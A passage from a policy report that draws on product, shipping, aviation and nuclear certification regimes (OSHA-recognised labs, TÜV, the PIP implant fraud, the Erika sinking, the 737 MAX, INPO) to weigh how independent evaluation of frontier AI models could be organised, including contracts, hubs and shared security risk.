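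6. The maker reports changes that could affect compliance. If a product stops complying, the laboratory and the maker have agreed procedures for recalling it, reworking it or removing the mark.

Only the second step is a test in the ordinary sense. The other steps are meant to ensure that the result for one sample still applies to the thousands of units people buy, and they are a large part of the business. Ongoing certification services brought in 33% of UL Solutions' revenue in 2023, compared with 27% for certification testing, according to Quartr's *UL Solutions (ULS) Registration Filing summary*.

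### How OSHA opened the market

OSHA's early rules accepted equipment approved by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" and named UL and Factory Mutual as examples. Other laboratories had no way to qualify. MET, a small company in Baltimore, applied in 1974 and waited 15 years. *Lenny and Goliath* (In Compliance Magazine, 1995), an account that strongly favors MET, describes two complaints from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition, and then a lawsuit by MET in 1982. OSHA settled and promised new rules by March 1984, but missed the date. MET sued again in 1987, and an exasperated judge gave the agency 120 days to issue the rules.

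The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (1988), deleted the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions. It required every laboratory to be able to perform the tests, control the products it approved, be independent of makers and employers, and have procedures for producing credible reports and handling complaints. OSHA said the change implied no criticism of either organization. A contractors' association objected that the public relied on familiar labels and might be confused, but OSHA found no evidence of this.

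OSHA gave UL and Factory Mutual temporary recognition for five years without the on-site reviews that their competitors faced. When OSHA let the temporary recognition continue past five years, MET sued a third time. The case revealed a memo in which OSHA's own lead auditor wrote that several UL programmes, some of which let makers do part of the testing, appeared to go beyond what the agency's rules allowed. After the court ordered OSHA to finish reviewing UL, the agency issued a broader interpretation of the rules in March 1995. A laboratory could now accept a maker's test data as long as the laboratory kept the final decision. OSHA recognised UL that June.

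In the magazine's view, OSHA changed the rules because UL couldn't meet them. Nobody had shown that UL's programmes endangered anyone, so the broader interpretation may have been sensible. But OSHA could hardly have refused recognition to a laboratory with at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances. An AI regulator that relied on METR alone would find it just as hard to refuse METR recognition.

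The magazine credits the new competition with lower prices and shorter waits, though it gives no figures. There were 21 recognised laboratories by November 2024, according to OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2024). Recognition lasts five years and covers particular sites and test standards. The agency carries out about 48 audits a year, which the laboratories pay for. About three organisations apply for the first time each year, and OSHA usually rejects two of them before the assessment stage.

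Competition also lets a maker look for a lenient laboratory. OSHA's rules make this harder by requiring a laboratory that takes over a product to obtain the previous laboratory's full report, records of the last 12 months of factory inspections, and evidence that the maker has dealt with any problems. The rule that laboratories must be completely independent of makers and employers has been harder to apply. In *Curtis-Straus LLC*, a notice about a laboratory seeking renewal, OSHA reported a preliminary finding that the laboratory did not meet this requirement. Since 2019 OSHA has put more weight on whether a laboratory can identify risks to its impartiality and eliminate or control them.

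Standards also need upkeep. Lab Manager reports that OSHA has removed a group of test standards from the scheme because the organisations that wrote them had withdrawn them. The replacement for one of them is a UL standard that several laboratories were already recognised to use.

### The boiler associations that became TÜV

In Germany, the owners of dangerous equipment organised the inspections themselves. On 28 January 1865, a steam boiler exploded in a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866* explains that the water had run low because of a crack that an inspection could have caught. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but Mannheim was in the more liberal state of Baden, which had no inspections.

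A year later, 22 business owners founded a society to inspect and insure boilers. Few others joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all boiler operators to do so. The society could then afford its first engineer, Carl Isambert. He found wedged safety valves, badly designed boilers, and staff who didn't know how to run them. He also gave advice, and on his second tour he found far fewer defects.

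Isambert and his colleagues had no common standard to inspect against, so they used their own judgement until 1881, when binding principles for testing materials came in. Guidelines for calculating the strength of boiler bodies followed in 1884. By then Germany had monitoring associations almost everywhere. Around 1900 the German states began to hand over their own inspection duties to the associations, which saved the states money and kept officials out of the factories.

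According to TÜV Rheinland, one of the companies that grew out of the associations, Germany had 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 boilers 20 years later. The rate fell by two thirds, from 3 explosions per 10,000 boilers to 1. Explosions are easier to count than the outcomes of most safety schemes, but some of the credit for the fall probably belongs to better boilers and the new standards, and TÜV Rheinland has an obvious interest in crediting the associations.

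The associations took the name TÜV, short for "technical monitoring association", in the 1930s, when the Nazi government put them under central control. They regained their autonomy after the war and expanded into inspecting cars, lifts and power plants. Since a 2002 ordinance, other authorised bodies have competed with them to inspect boilers and lifts.

Each inspector worked for an association of owners, so a single owner who disliked his findings could not easily replace him. The association also insured boilers, at least in Mannheim's original plan, so its members shared an interest in careful work. TÜV Rheinland later worked for individual makers as well, including by certifying medical devices.

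### Notified bodies and the PIP fraud

The EU divides the work differently for medical devices and many other products. The law states what a product must achieve, for example that a device must not endanger patients, and standards bodies write harmonised standards with the technical detail. A maker that follows one is presumed to comply with the law, as a company that follows EN 18286 is under the AI Act, but it can also prove compliance in another way. Makers can declare low-risk products compliant themselves. For riskier ones they need a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against the law. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, and puts the CE mark on the product once it has the certificate.

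The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) got a fraudulent product through this system. It sold nearly half a million breast implants from 2001 to 2010 and exported 84% of its output to 64 countries, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). The implants contained a cheap silicone gel that was not approved for medical use and made them more likely to rupture.

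TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for the breast implant maker PIP, has maintained that it was supposed to inspect the manufacturing process and not the implants themselves, Medical Xpress reported in *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). An auditor could therefore approve PIP's procedures without finding out what was in the implants, and a management certificate for an AI company has the same limitation.

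PIP's purchases should have aroused suspicion even if nobody had opened an implant. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made.

The courts took years to settle who was responsible:

- In 2013 a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable. An appeal court reversed this in 2015 and told the women to repay their compensation.
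- In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty of surveillance, but must take all necessary measures once there are signs that a device may not comply. Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, summarises the ruling.
- In 2018 France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the 2015 decision, which had affected about 1,700 women, and ordered a retrial, as Courthouse News' *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling* reports.
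- In February 2021 the Aix court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. A Paris court also found it negligent that May, according to Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021).
- In May 2023 the Court of Cassation confirmed that the certifier had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.
- In January 2026 a court in Toulon awarded 371 women final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each, the first of a series of such decisions expected over two years. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* describes the earlier payments as advances.

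The appeal courts reached very different conclusions in 2021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the French criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence.

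TÜV Rheinland could be both a victim of fraud and negligent, because part of a certifier's job is to detect false claims. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns notified bodies that a maker's fraud may not protect them if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the Court of Cassation accepted in January 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts.

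### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, closes several of the gaps that PIP exploited. A national authority can no longer approve a notified body alone, because experts from the Commission and other EU countries take part in the assessment. Notified bodies must audit makers every year, and at least once every five years they must arrive unannounced and test samples. For the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a maker bought matches the number of devices it finished. That check would probably have exposed PIP. The rule on unannounced visits is still modest compared with the one for American factories that make certified electrical equipment, which get at least ten such visits over five years.

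Every existing notified body had to apply again under the new law, and capacity ran short. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) described a "major bottleneck" and predicted that wider surveillance duties would add to it. By October 2022, makers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to European Commission figures. Makers were partly to blame because many had prepared late or submitted incomplete files.

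In March 2023, the EU postponed the stricter law's deadline because essential devices were at risk of running short. Instead of having until May 2024, makers that met certain conditions could sell higher-risk devices under their old certificates until the end of 2027 and other devices until the end of 2028. The delay let many products stay on the market for several more years based on checks that the EU had already judged inadequate.

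### How much of this works for AI?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) presents TÜV as a model and urges the AI industry to create trusted assessors before its first disaster. The boiler owners behind TÜV acted only after a fatal explosion, and most joined only when a ministry pressed them. But Isambert did useful work for more than a decade before he had a binding standard to apply, so AI evaluators don't have to wait for JTC 21's standards.

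He also had a much easier subject than AI evaluators do. Boilers fail in a small number of ways, most of them visible to a trained engineer, and explosions are widely noticed. An AI model can have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. An evaluator also couldn't prove its worth by counting biological attacks, because there might be none for years whether its tests were good or bad.

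Publishing an AI safety test causes another difficulty, because a developer that trains its model on the questions may change little except the score. By contrast, a maker that designs a plug to pass a published insulation test usually ends up with a better insulated plug. Keeping the questions private, as SecureBio does, avoids this problem but prevents rival evaluators from running the same test. For AI to have the kind of competition that OSHA created, evaluators would have to share their private questions or show that different sets of questions give comparable results.

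The most obvious difference is that a device has a fixed design, while a developer can change an AI model or its safeguards at any time. Two inspections a year would miss most of these changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This serves the same purpose as factory inspection, on a schedule that suits software. Software is easier to check in one way, because copies of a model can be exactly identical and a digital fingerprint of the weights can confirm it, so an evaluator doesn't have to worry about a bad batch. An employee of UL Solutions is among the many contributors to the Brundage paper.

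Several parts of product certification would need little adaptation:

- OSHA recognises laboratories for particular standards. An AI accreditor could likewise recognise SecureBio for biology without vouching for it on cyber attacks.
- A developer could have a contractual duty to report changes that might affect a finding.
- Evaluators could make unannounced checks by using a model through ordinary customer accounts and comparing its behaviour with that of the version they tested. This would catch a weakened filter, but not a model that the company uses only internally.
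- An auditor could compare a developer's computing power with the training runs it has declared, much as the Aix court compared gel with implants. A large enough discrepancy might be visible even without the full account that AAL-3 requires.

Recalls would work only for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the company can switch them off within minutes. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

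The certification mark is the hardest part to transfer to AI. A UL mark means that a product meets a standard based on long experience of how such products fail. OSHA expects laboratories to have a procedure for new technologies that a standard doesn't fully cover, but they must still use standards that OSHA has recognized them to test against. That may work for an unusual battery charger, but a frontier model with a new ability may have no relevant standard, and a mark on it would suggest that the evaluator knows more than it does. A dated report that covers a particular version and states the limits of the evaluation is closer to what evaluators can honestly provide.

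Liability like that in the PIP judgments could also limit who can afford to certify a model. The advances ordered in Aix alone, at €3,000 for each of 13,000 women, come to about €39 million. TÜV Rheinland is a large international company, but a liability of that size would ruin most AI evaluators. An evaluator facing that risk might look harder for problems or refuse to assess the most dangerous models.

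*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine evaluation regimes and concludes that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that use a model's internals. Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits, security audits and black-box tests mainly to private evaluators under public oversight. That would take some of the most sensitive work away from assessors paid by developers, but it wouldn't remove the shortage of skilled people. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees. If a government made certification compulsory before it had these staff, it might have to extend deadlines, as the EU did for medical devices, while developers kept releasing models.

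## How are ships, aircraft and nuclear plants assessed?

Oil tankers, airliners and nuclear reactors resemble frontier AI in several ways. An assessor cannot buy a spare one and cut it open, as a product laboratory can with a plug. These systems are also too complex for an outsider to check completely, most of the people who understand them work in the industry, and much of the design is confidential. For assessment, shipping relies on private societies that shipowners pay. In the United States, aviation relies heavily on the manufacturer's own engineers, and nuclear operators inspect one another.

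### Ship classification societies

In 1760 the marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to assess the ships they were asked to cover. They graded each hull with a letter and its equipment as good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment grades, which is the origin of the expression "A1", according to *Classification societies* (2022) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS members no longer grade ships. A ship is either "in class" or out of class, depending on whether it meets a society's rules.

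A classification society writes its own rules for a ship's structure and essential machinery. Its engineers check the plans, and its surveyors attend the construction, visit the makers of steel and engines, and go on the sea trials. If the ship meets the rules, the society issues a certificate, and the ship then needs regular surveys to stay in class. A surveyor may see the ship only once a year and can check only a sample of the structure, so the society depends on the owner to report any damage between surveys. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) stresses that the certificate does not guarantee that the ship is seaworthy.

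Shipowners pay classification societies to survey their ships, but the societies also act for governments. The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, must make sure it meets international safety conventions. Many flag states don't have enough qualified staff around the world, so they delegate the surveys to a classification society. The same surveyor can therefore be working for both the owner and the government that is supposed to regulate the owner.

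Seven leading societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, but IACS (2022) estimates that its members class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade. Members agree on common requirements, write them into their own rules, and must comply with the association's quality scheme. They cannot hold interests in shipowners or shipbuilders, though they still depend on shipowners' fees for income.

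An owner who dislikes one classification society's demands can try another. A blog at the University of Greenwich calls this "class hopping" and says owners of substandard ships tend to avoid the stricter societies. The societies also compete for business, and Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* promises owners a move "as straightforward and seamless as possible".

IACS tries to prevent abuse with a transfer procedure. The new society must take over the repairs and inspections that the old society demanded, and report back to the old society. The procedure is still in use and is the basis for the Polish society's current rules, Polski Rejestr Statków's *Transfer of Class* (2025).

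### The Erika

The oil tanker Erika left Dunkirk in December 1999 with about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It cracked in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay and broke in two on 12 December. The French navy rescued the whole crew, but the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. France's commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM) traced the ship's history in its *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*. In 24 years the ship had had eight names and four classification societies, all members of IACS. The commission could not establish with certainty who ultimately owned it.

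The ship's weakest point was a pair of ballast tanks, which hold sea water to keep a ship stable. In April 1997 Bureau Veritas, its society at the time, found parts of the tanks' frames so decayed that the owner had to replace them. The special survey, a particularly strict inspection held every five years, was due in mid-1998. The owner chose that moment to switch to the Italian society RINA.

RINA was not simply a lenient inspector, since it had turned the Erika down in February 1998 after a two-day visit found deck plating that had lost between 18% and 68% of its thickness. It accepted the ship in June, when the Erika entered a yard in Montenegro for repairs. The yard replaced more than 100 tonnes of steel, according to The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions*.

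The ship had no shortage of inspections after that, but few of the inspectors went inside the tanks:

| Date | Inspector | What happened in the ballast tanks |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1998 | RINA, special survey | Gauging showed that some deck frames had lost up to 27% of their thickness |
| November 1998 to December 1999 | Inspectors for six oil companies, seven visits | No inspection of the structure |
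| May 1999 | Port inspectors in Sardinia | No inspection; they checked certificates |
| 12 November 1999 | Port inspectors in Russia | No inspection; they checked papers and equipment |
| 22 to 24 November 1999 | RINA, annual survey | The surveyor saw thinning in the deck stiffeners but did not measure it |

After the last survey, RINA asked for new measurements to be taken before January 2000 and let the ship keep sailing. A contractor reportedly came aboard at the next port but postponed the work because some equipment was missing. The ship broke up 18 days after the survey ended.

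MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000) reports the official finding that the Erika would have survived if it had been as seaworthy as the classification societies claimed 20 days earlier. RINA instead blamed the loss on a crack below the waterline that someone misjudged and mishandled, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. ITIC's *ERIKA* recounts that experts appointed by the French courts concluded that severe corrosion in the ballast tanks had made the loss inevitable. France's Court of Cassation upheld RINA's criminal conviction for the pollution in 2012.

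RINA and Bureau Veritas both said they had followed the IACS rules. They may be right, because the rules themselves may have required too little. RINA's contractor took about 7,000 thickness measurements in 1998 using the prescribed procedure, but the commission still thought this too few for a ship of the Erika's size. RINA had also classed other doubtful ships. After new internal checks, it withdrew class from 22 ships in the first three months of 2000, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000).

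### What port inspectors can catch

Under port state control, a country can inspect foreign ships that call at its ports and detain them until the owner fixes any serious faults. Port inspectors don't work for the owner, the classification society or the flag state, so they can expose a poor survey by any of them. They choose ships partly by a score that reflects the ship's age, its past detentions, and the records of its flag state and society. A society that passes bad ships can therefore bring extra inspections on its other clients, which gives good owners a reason to leave it.

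Port inspectors found signs of trouble on the Erika. In December 1997, inspectors in Rotterdam held it for 24 hours over several faults, including a corroded wall in the crew's quarters, and informed Bureau Veritas. In May 1998, inspectors in Norway noted corrosion of the hull and asked other ports to give the ship priority for inspection. A year later, inspectors in Sardinia carried out what they called an extended inspection, but they looked only at the certificates. They found nothing wrong with them, and the ship lost its priority status.

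The law firm Hesketh Henry counts 16 port inspections and five detentions between 1991 and 1999. None of the inspections examined the internal structure thoroughly. Ships are usually loading or unloading in port, which makes it hard to enter the tanks. The oil companies' inspectors had the same problem and repeated what the ship's masters told them.

Another inspection of this kind would not have prevented the loss of the Erika. Similarly, five AI evaluators who can only query a model may all miss something that one evaluator with access to its training records would find.

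The transfer procedure would be worth copying in AI. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Those terms could require a developer that replaces METR, for example, to give METR's unresolved findings to the next evaluator, who would have to follow them up. Governments could also copy port inspection by testing any model on sale in their territory, regardless of who assessed it before.

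The survey itself is much harder to copy for AI. A surveyor can measure how much steel is left in a ship's frame and look up how much the ship needs, but there is no comparable minimum standard for an AI model's safeguards.

### Aircraft makers that certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets American safety standards for airliners and must certify each design before airlines can fly it. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every calculation and test, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. A company such as Boeing sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

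The FAA and Boeing first agree which rules apply and which decisions the FAA will keep for itself. Members of the unit then review the remaining designs and test results, and certify on the FAA's behalf that they comply. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the final certificate. The unit's members know the aircraft very well, but Boeing pays them, and their managers want the aircraft finished on time.

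The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

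The US House Transportation Committee investigated the Boeing 737 Max crashes for 18 months. It blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*). Boeing did not dispute that it had made mistakes, and said it had "learned many hard lessons" (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020).

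The House Transportation Committee used the term "conflicted representation" to describe the position of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing also did not classify the 737 Max's MCAS software as a safety-critical system. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, the committee concluded that Boeing had played down the software's novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. A regulator that delegates must still decide what to examine itself, and the FAA made that decision using information from Boeing, the company it was regulating.

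Plane & Pilot also reports that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, a problem that ending delegation would not have solved. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told the committee that the certification system was not broken, but accepted that it could improve.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened its rules through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For airliners, the FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assign safety advisers to the unit. Members can talk to the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work can be fined. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, as MCAS did. Before it delegates decisions about critical design features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how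 pilots will react.

AI developers test their own models, so in practice the public relies on company staff, as it does in aviation. But while the FAA could ground the 737 MAX, no American agency has to certify a frontier model before release, and none has a certificate to withdraw if something goes wrong.

If a government delegated AI testing to developers, it would need similar protection for the employees who sign off on the results, and its own way of finding out which systems matter. The same applies to outside evaluators who work from an agreed list of claims, as Apollo does at OpenAI.

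### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities concluded that one company's accident could ruin them all, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026.

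INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, most of it from dues that depend on how many sites and reactors each member has. Unlike a shipowner, a utility can't pay a rival inspector instead.

The institute writes its standards with the utilities, and these standards often go beyond what the law requires. An evaluation team visits each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews have usually involved 18 to 25 people, who examine areas such as maintenance, engineering and radiation protection and watch the operators deal with simulated emergencies. Visits between full reviews involve fewer people, and a plant that performs well gets a smaller team.

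INPO also monitors performance data from every plant between visits. A utility can use the same data to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes.

Many of INPO's inspectors come from the nuclear industry. Utilities lend it about a third of its technical staff, typically for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. This gives it current expertise that it would struggle to hire. For AI, Brundage and colleagues instead recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. That is safer where companies are fierce rivals, but it would temporarily keep some of the few qualified people out of evaluation.

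At the end of a visit, the team tells the utility's chief executive how the plant scored on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 is excellent, and a 5 means the margin of nuclear safety is substantially reduced. The scores date from a 1983 workshop for chief executives, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). When the report was written, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

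Neither INPO nor the utilities publish the reports. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they are confident that it will keep what they say private and use it constructively.

Other chief executives supply much of the pressure to improve. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting where they discuss INPO's plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors in Michigan, but was less clear about some of its coal-fired units.

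Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, adds to this pressure. It receives INPO's reports, and the results affect what members pay. If a utility won't fix a serious problem, INPO can raise it with the utility's chief executive, then with its board, and finally suspend the utility's membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance.

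The NRC inspects the plants separately and enforces the law. Its staff can observe some INPO evaluations if the utility agrees. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility, and it must make sure the NRC knows if the utility doesn't report it. Private scores are easier to accept when a public regulator can enter the same plant and publish what it finds. The public would have to trust an AI institute much more if it kept its ratings private and there were no such regulator.

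### Has peer inspection worked?

In the early 1980s, the typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. These figures come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and some of the credit must go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and better equipment. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

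INPO's inspections have not caught every problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which belonged to INPO like every other plant, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO called the case a defining moment for the industry and blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture.

The system is now under strain because new companies want to build reactors. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. A representative of Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

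The NRC plans to reduce its own inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he describes INPO's process as far more intrusive than the NRC's. His argument may be reasonable for utilities that have been INPO members for decades, but it is weak when applied to companies that haven't joined. An AI regulator that relied on a voluntary institute would have the same problem with any developer that stayed out.

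### Why AI developers have less reason to police one another

Nuclear operators have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability, they share the cost of a major accident at any American plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says this makes them one another's insurers. They also share the political consequences. The 2011 Fukushima accident damaged the prospects for new reactors in the United States and led Germany to close its nuclear plants.

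If OpenAI caused a disaster, Anthropic would not automatically have to pay for it and might even gain customers. Anthropic could also suffer if the disaster led to strict new laws or a public backlash, so the two companies have some common interest in preventing one. But these harms are less certain than a bill, and a company in a close race may decide to risk them. A law that made developers pay for one another's disasters would strengthen their incentive to prevent them, though careful developers could reasonably object to insuring careless ones.

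The other major difference is how much companies need to keep secret. Utilities sell electricity, often in separate regions, and generally buy their reactors from specialist suppliers. One utility can tell another how it prevented a pump failure without revealing what its business depends on. Even so, INPO's members keep some information private, such as data on power markets, and INPO expects them not to use what they learn for commercial advantage.

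AI developers could copy INPO's exchange of information more easily than its peer inspections. Much of an AI developer's commercial advantage comes from how it trains its models, and engineers on loan from Google could not inspect OpenAI's training code without learning things useful to Google. Developers could more easily share reports of incidents, attacks on safeguards and monitoring failures, and leave detailed inspections to people who don't work for a rival.

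| | Ships | Aircraft (United States) | Nuclear plants (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | Classification societies, with common requirements from IACS; governments agree international conventions | FAA | INPO with its members; NRC writes the legal requirements |
| Who assesses | The classification society | The manufacturer's authorised staff and FAA engineers | INPO staff and people from other utilities |
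| Who pays | The shipowner | The manufacturer pays its own staff; taxpayers largely fund the FAA | Utilities, through dues |
| Who supervises | The flag state and IACS; port inspectors check the ships | FAA | INPO's board, mostly utility chief executives; NRC regulates the plants separately |
| Who sees the report | The owner and the flag state; the ship's class status is public | The manufacturer and the FAA; the certificate is public | The utility and its insurer, but not the public |

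## How can one organisation link many assessors, developers and standards bodies?

Every American nuclear utility works with the same inspection institute, but AI developers make a separate agreement with each evaluator. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to have Apollo Research work inside the company for four months and Transluce for six weeks. One criticism, in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), is that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically share non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

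An organisation could handle some of the bargaining between assessors and developers once, on behalf of everyone, and tell standards bodies what the assessors learn. How much it can achieve depends on how much it controls.

### Five forms

| Form | Who signs with the developer | Who holds the confidential data | Who decides the method | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts | Each assessor | Each assessor, within its scope | The assessor | The assessor, on whatever terms it negotiated |
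| Lead evaluator with subcontractors | The lead | The lead, which passes on what specialists need | Specialists, with the lead's approval | The lead |
| Membership association | Each member, ideally on common terms | Each member | Each member | Each member, ideally with an agreed minimum of freedom |
| Owner of a standard that also tests | The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner, often in the form of a certificate |
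| Clearing house | The clearing house | The assessor it assigns | The assigned assessor | The assigned assessor, under standing rules |

When assessors have separate contracts with a developer, the developer is in practice the central party. OpenAI knows the scope of all four of its embedded assessments. It also has its own protocols for them, including rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can share information with each other only as far as their confidentiality terms allow.

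The danger of using a lead evaluator is that a subcontracted specialist, such as a virologist, can't publicly disagree with the lead's conclusion unless her subcontract gives her that right. The biology consortium that FAR.AI leads has a similar structure, although its customer is the European Commission rather than a developer.

A membership association has the least control of the five. It can recommend that every contract include a right to publish, but each member still has to persuade the developer to agree.

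Underwriters Laboratories spent most of its history both writing standards and testing products against them. A body like this produces consistent results, but any mistake in its standard is repeated in every test. METR is in a somewhat similar position because it both defines and measures the time horizon, though it doesn't issue certificates.

A developer asks a clearing house for an assessment, and the clearing house chooses the assessor. It needs to know only enough to make a sensible match. If it sets the publication rules in advance, nobody can renegotiate them after a bad result. Frontier developers still choose the assessors for their voluntary programmes, so this arrangement is untried in those programmes.

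### Ninety contracts or 21

Suppose 15 specialist teams each work with the same 6 developers. Contracting directly, they would need 6 × 15 = 90 contracts. If each organisation instead signs one contract with a central hub, the total is 6 + 15 = 21. Adding a seventh developer would require 15 more contracts without the hub, but only one with it.

This comparison overstates the hub's advantage, because no developer is likely to use all 15 teams. OpenAI has four assessors in its first phase. If all six developers had four, they would need 24 separate contracts, only three more than the 21 needed with a hub. With *d* developers, *s* teams and an average of *k* teams per developer, a hub reduces the number of contracts only if *dk* is greater than *d* + *s*. In this example, *k* has to be above 3.5.

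Even with a hub, someone still has to settle the model version, safeguards and timetable for each assignment. The hub mainly saves the parties from repeatedly negotiating liability, security and redactions. But a standard contract would do much the same. Ninety pairs of assessors and developers could sign one document after a single negotiation, and an association could organise this without holding anyone's contract or data.

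The case for a hub is stronger when standards bodies are included. If there were three, and every organisation talked directly to every organisation in the other two groups, there would be 90 + 18 + 45 = 153 lines of communication. A hub would need 24. An evaluator that found a flaw in a common test method could report it once to the hub, instead of finding the right committee in each standards body.

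### What a hub costs

When one of 90 contracts breaks down, one team loses access to one developer. If a developer stops working with the hub, all 15 teams lose access to that developer, and if the hub fails, they lose access to all six.

With a hub, a developer that wants gentler reports also has fewer people to win over. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. But a hub can bargain harder than a small nonprofit, because a company can do without one evaluator more easily than without fifteen. Developers could still put pressure on a hub that works with only six of them, since losing one would hurt it.

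Theft is easier to quantify. Suppose every organisation has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If 15 teams each hold a fifteenth of the developers' secrets, there is a 26% chance that at least one team loses its share. If one hub holds everything, the chance of a breach is only 2%, but the thief gets everything. The average loss is the same either way. A hub could probably afford better security than a small team, but it would attract more capable attackers. A clearing house that never holds the data avoids most of this risk.

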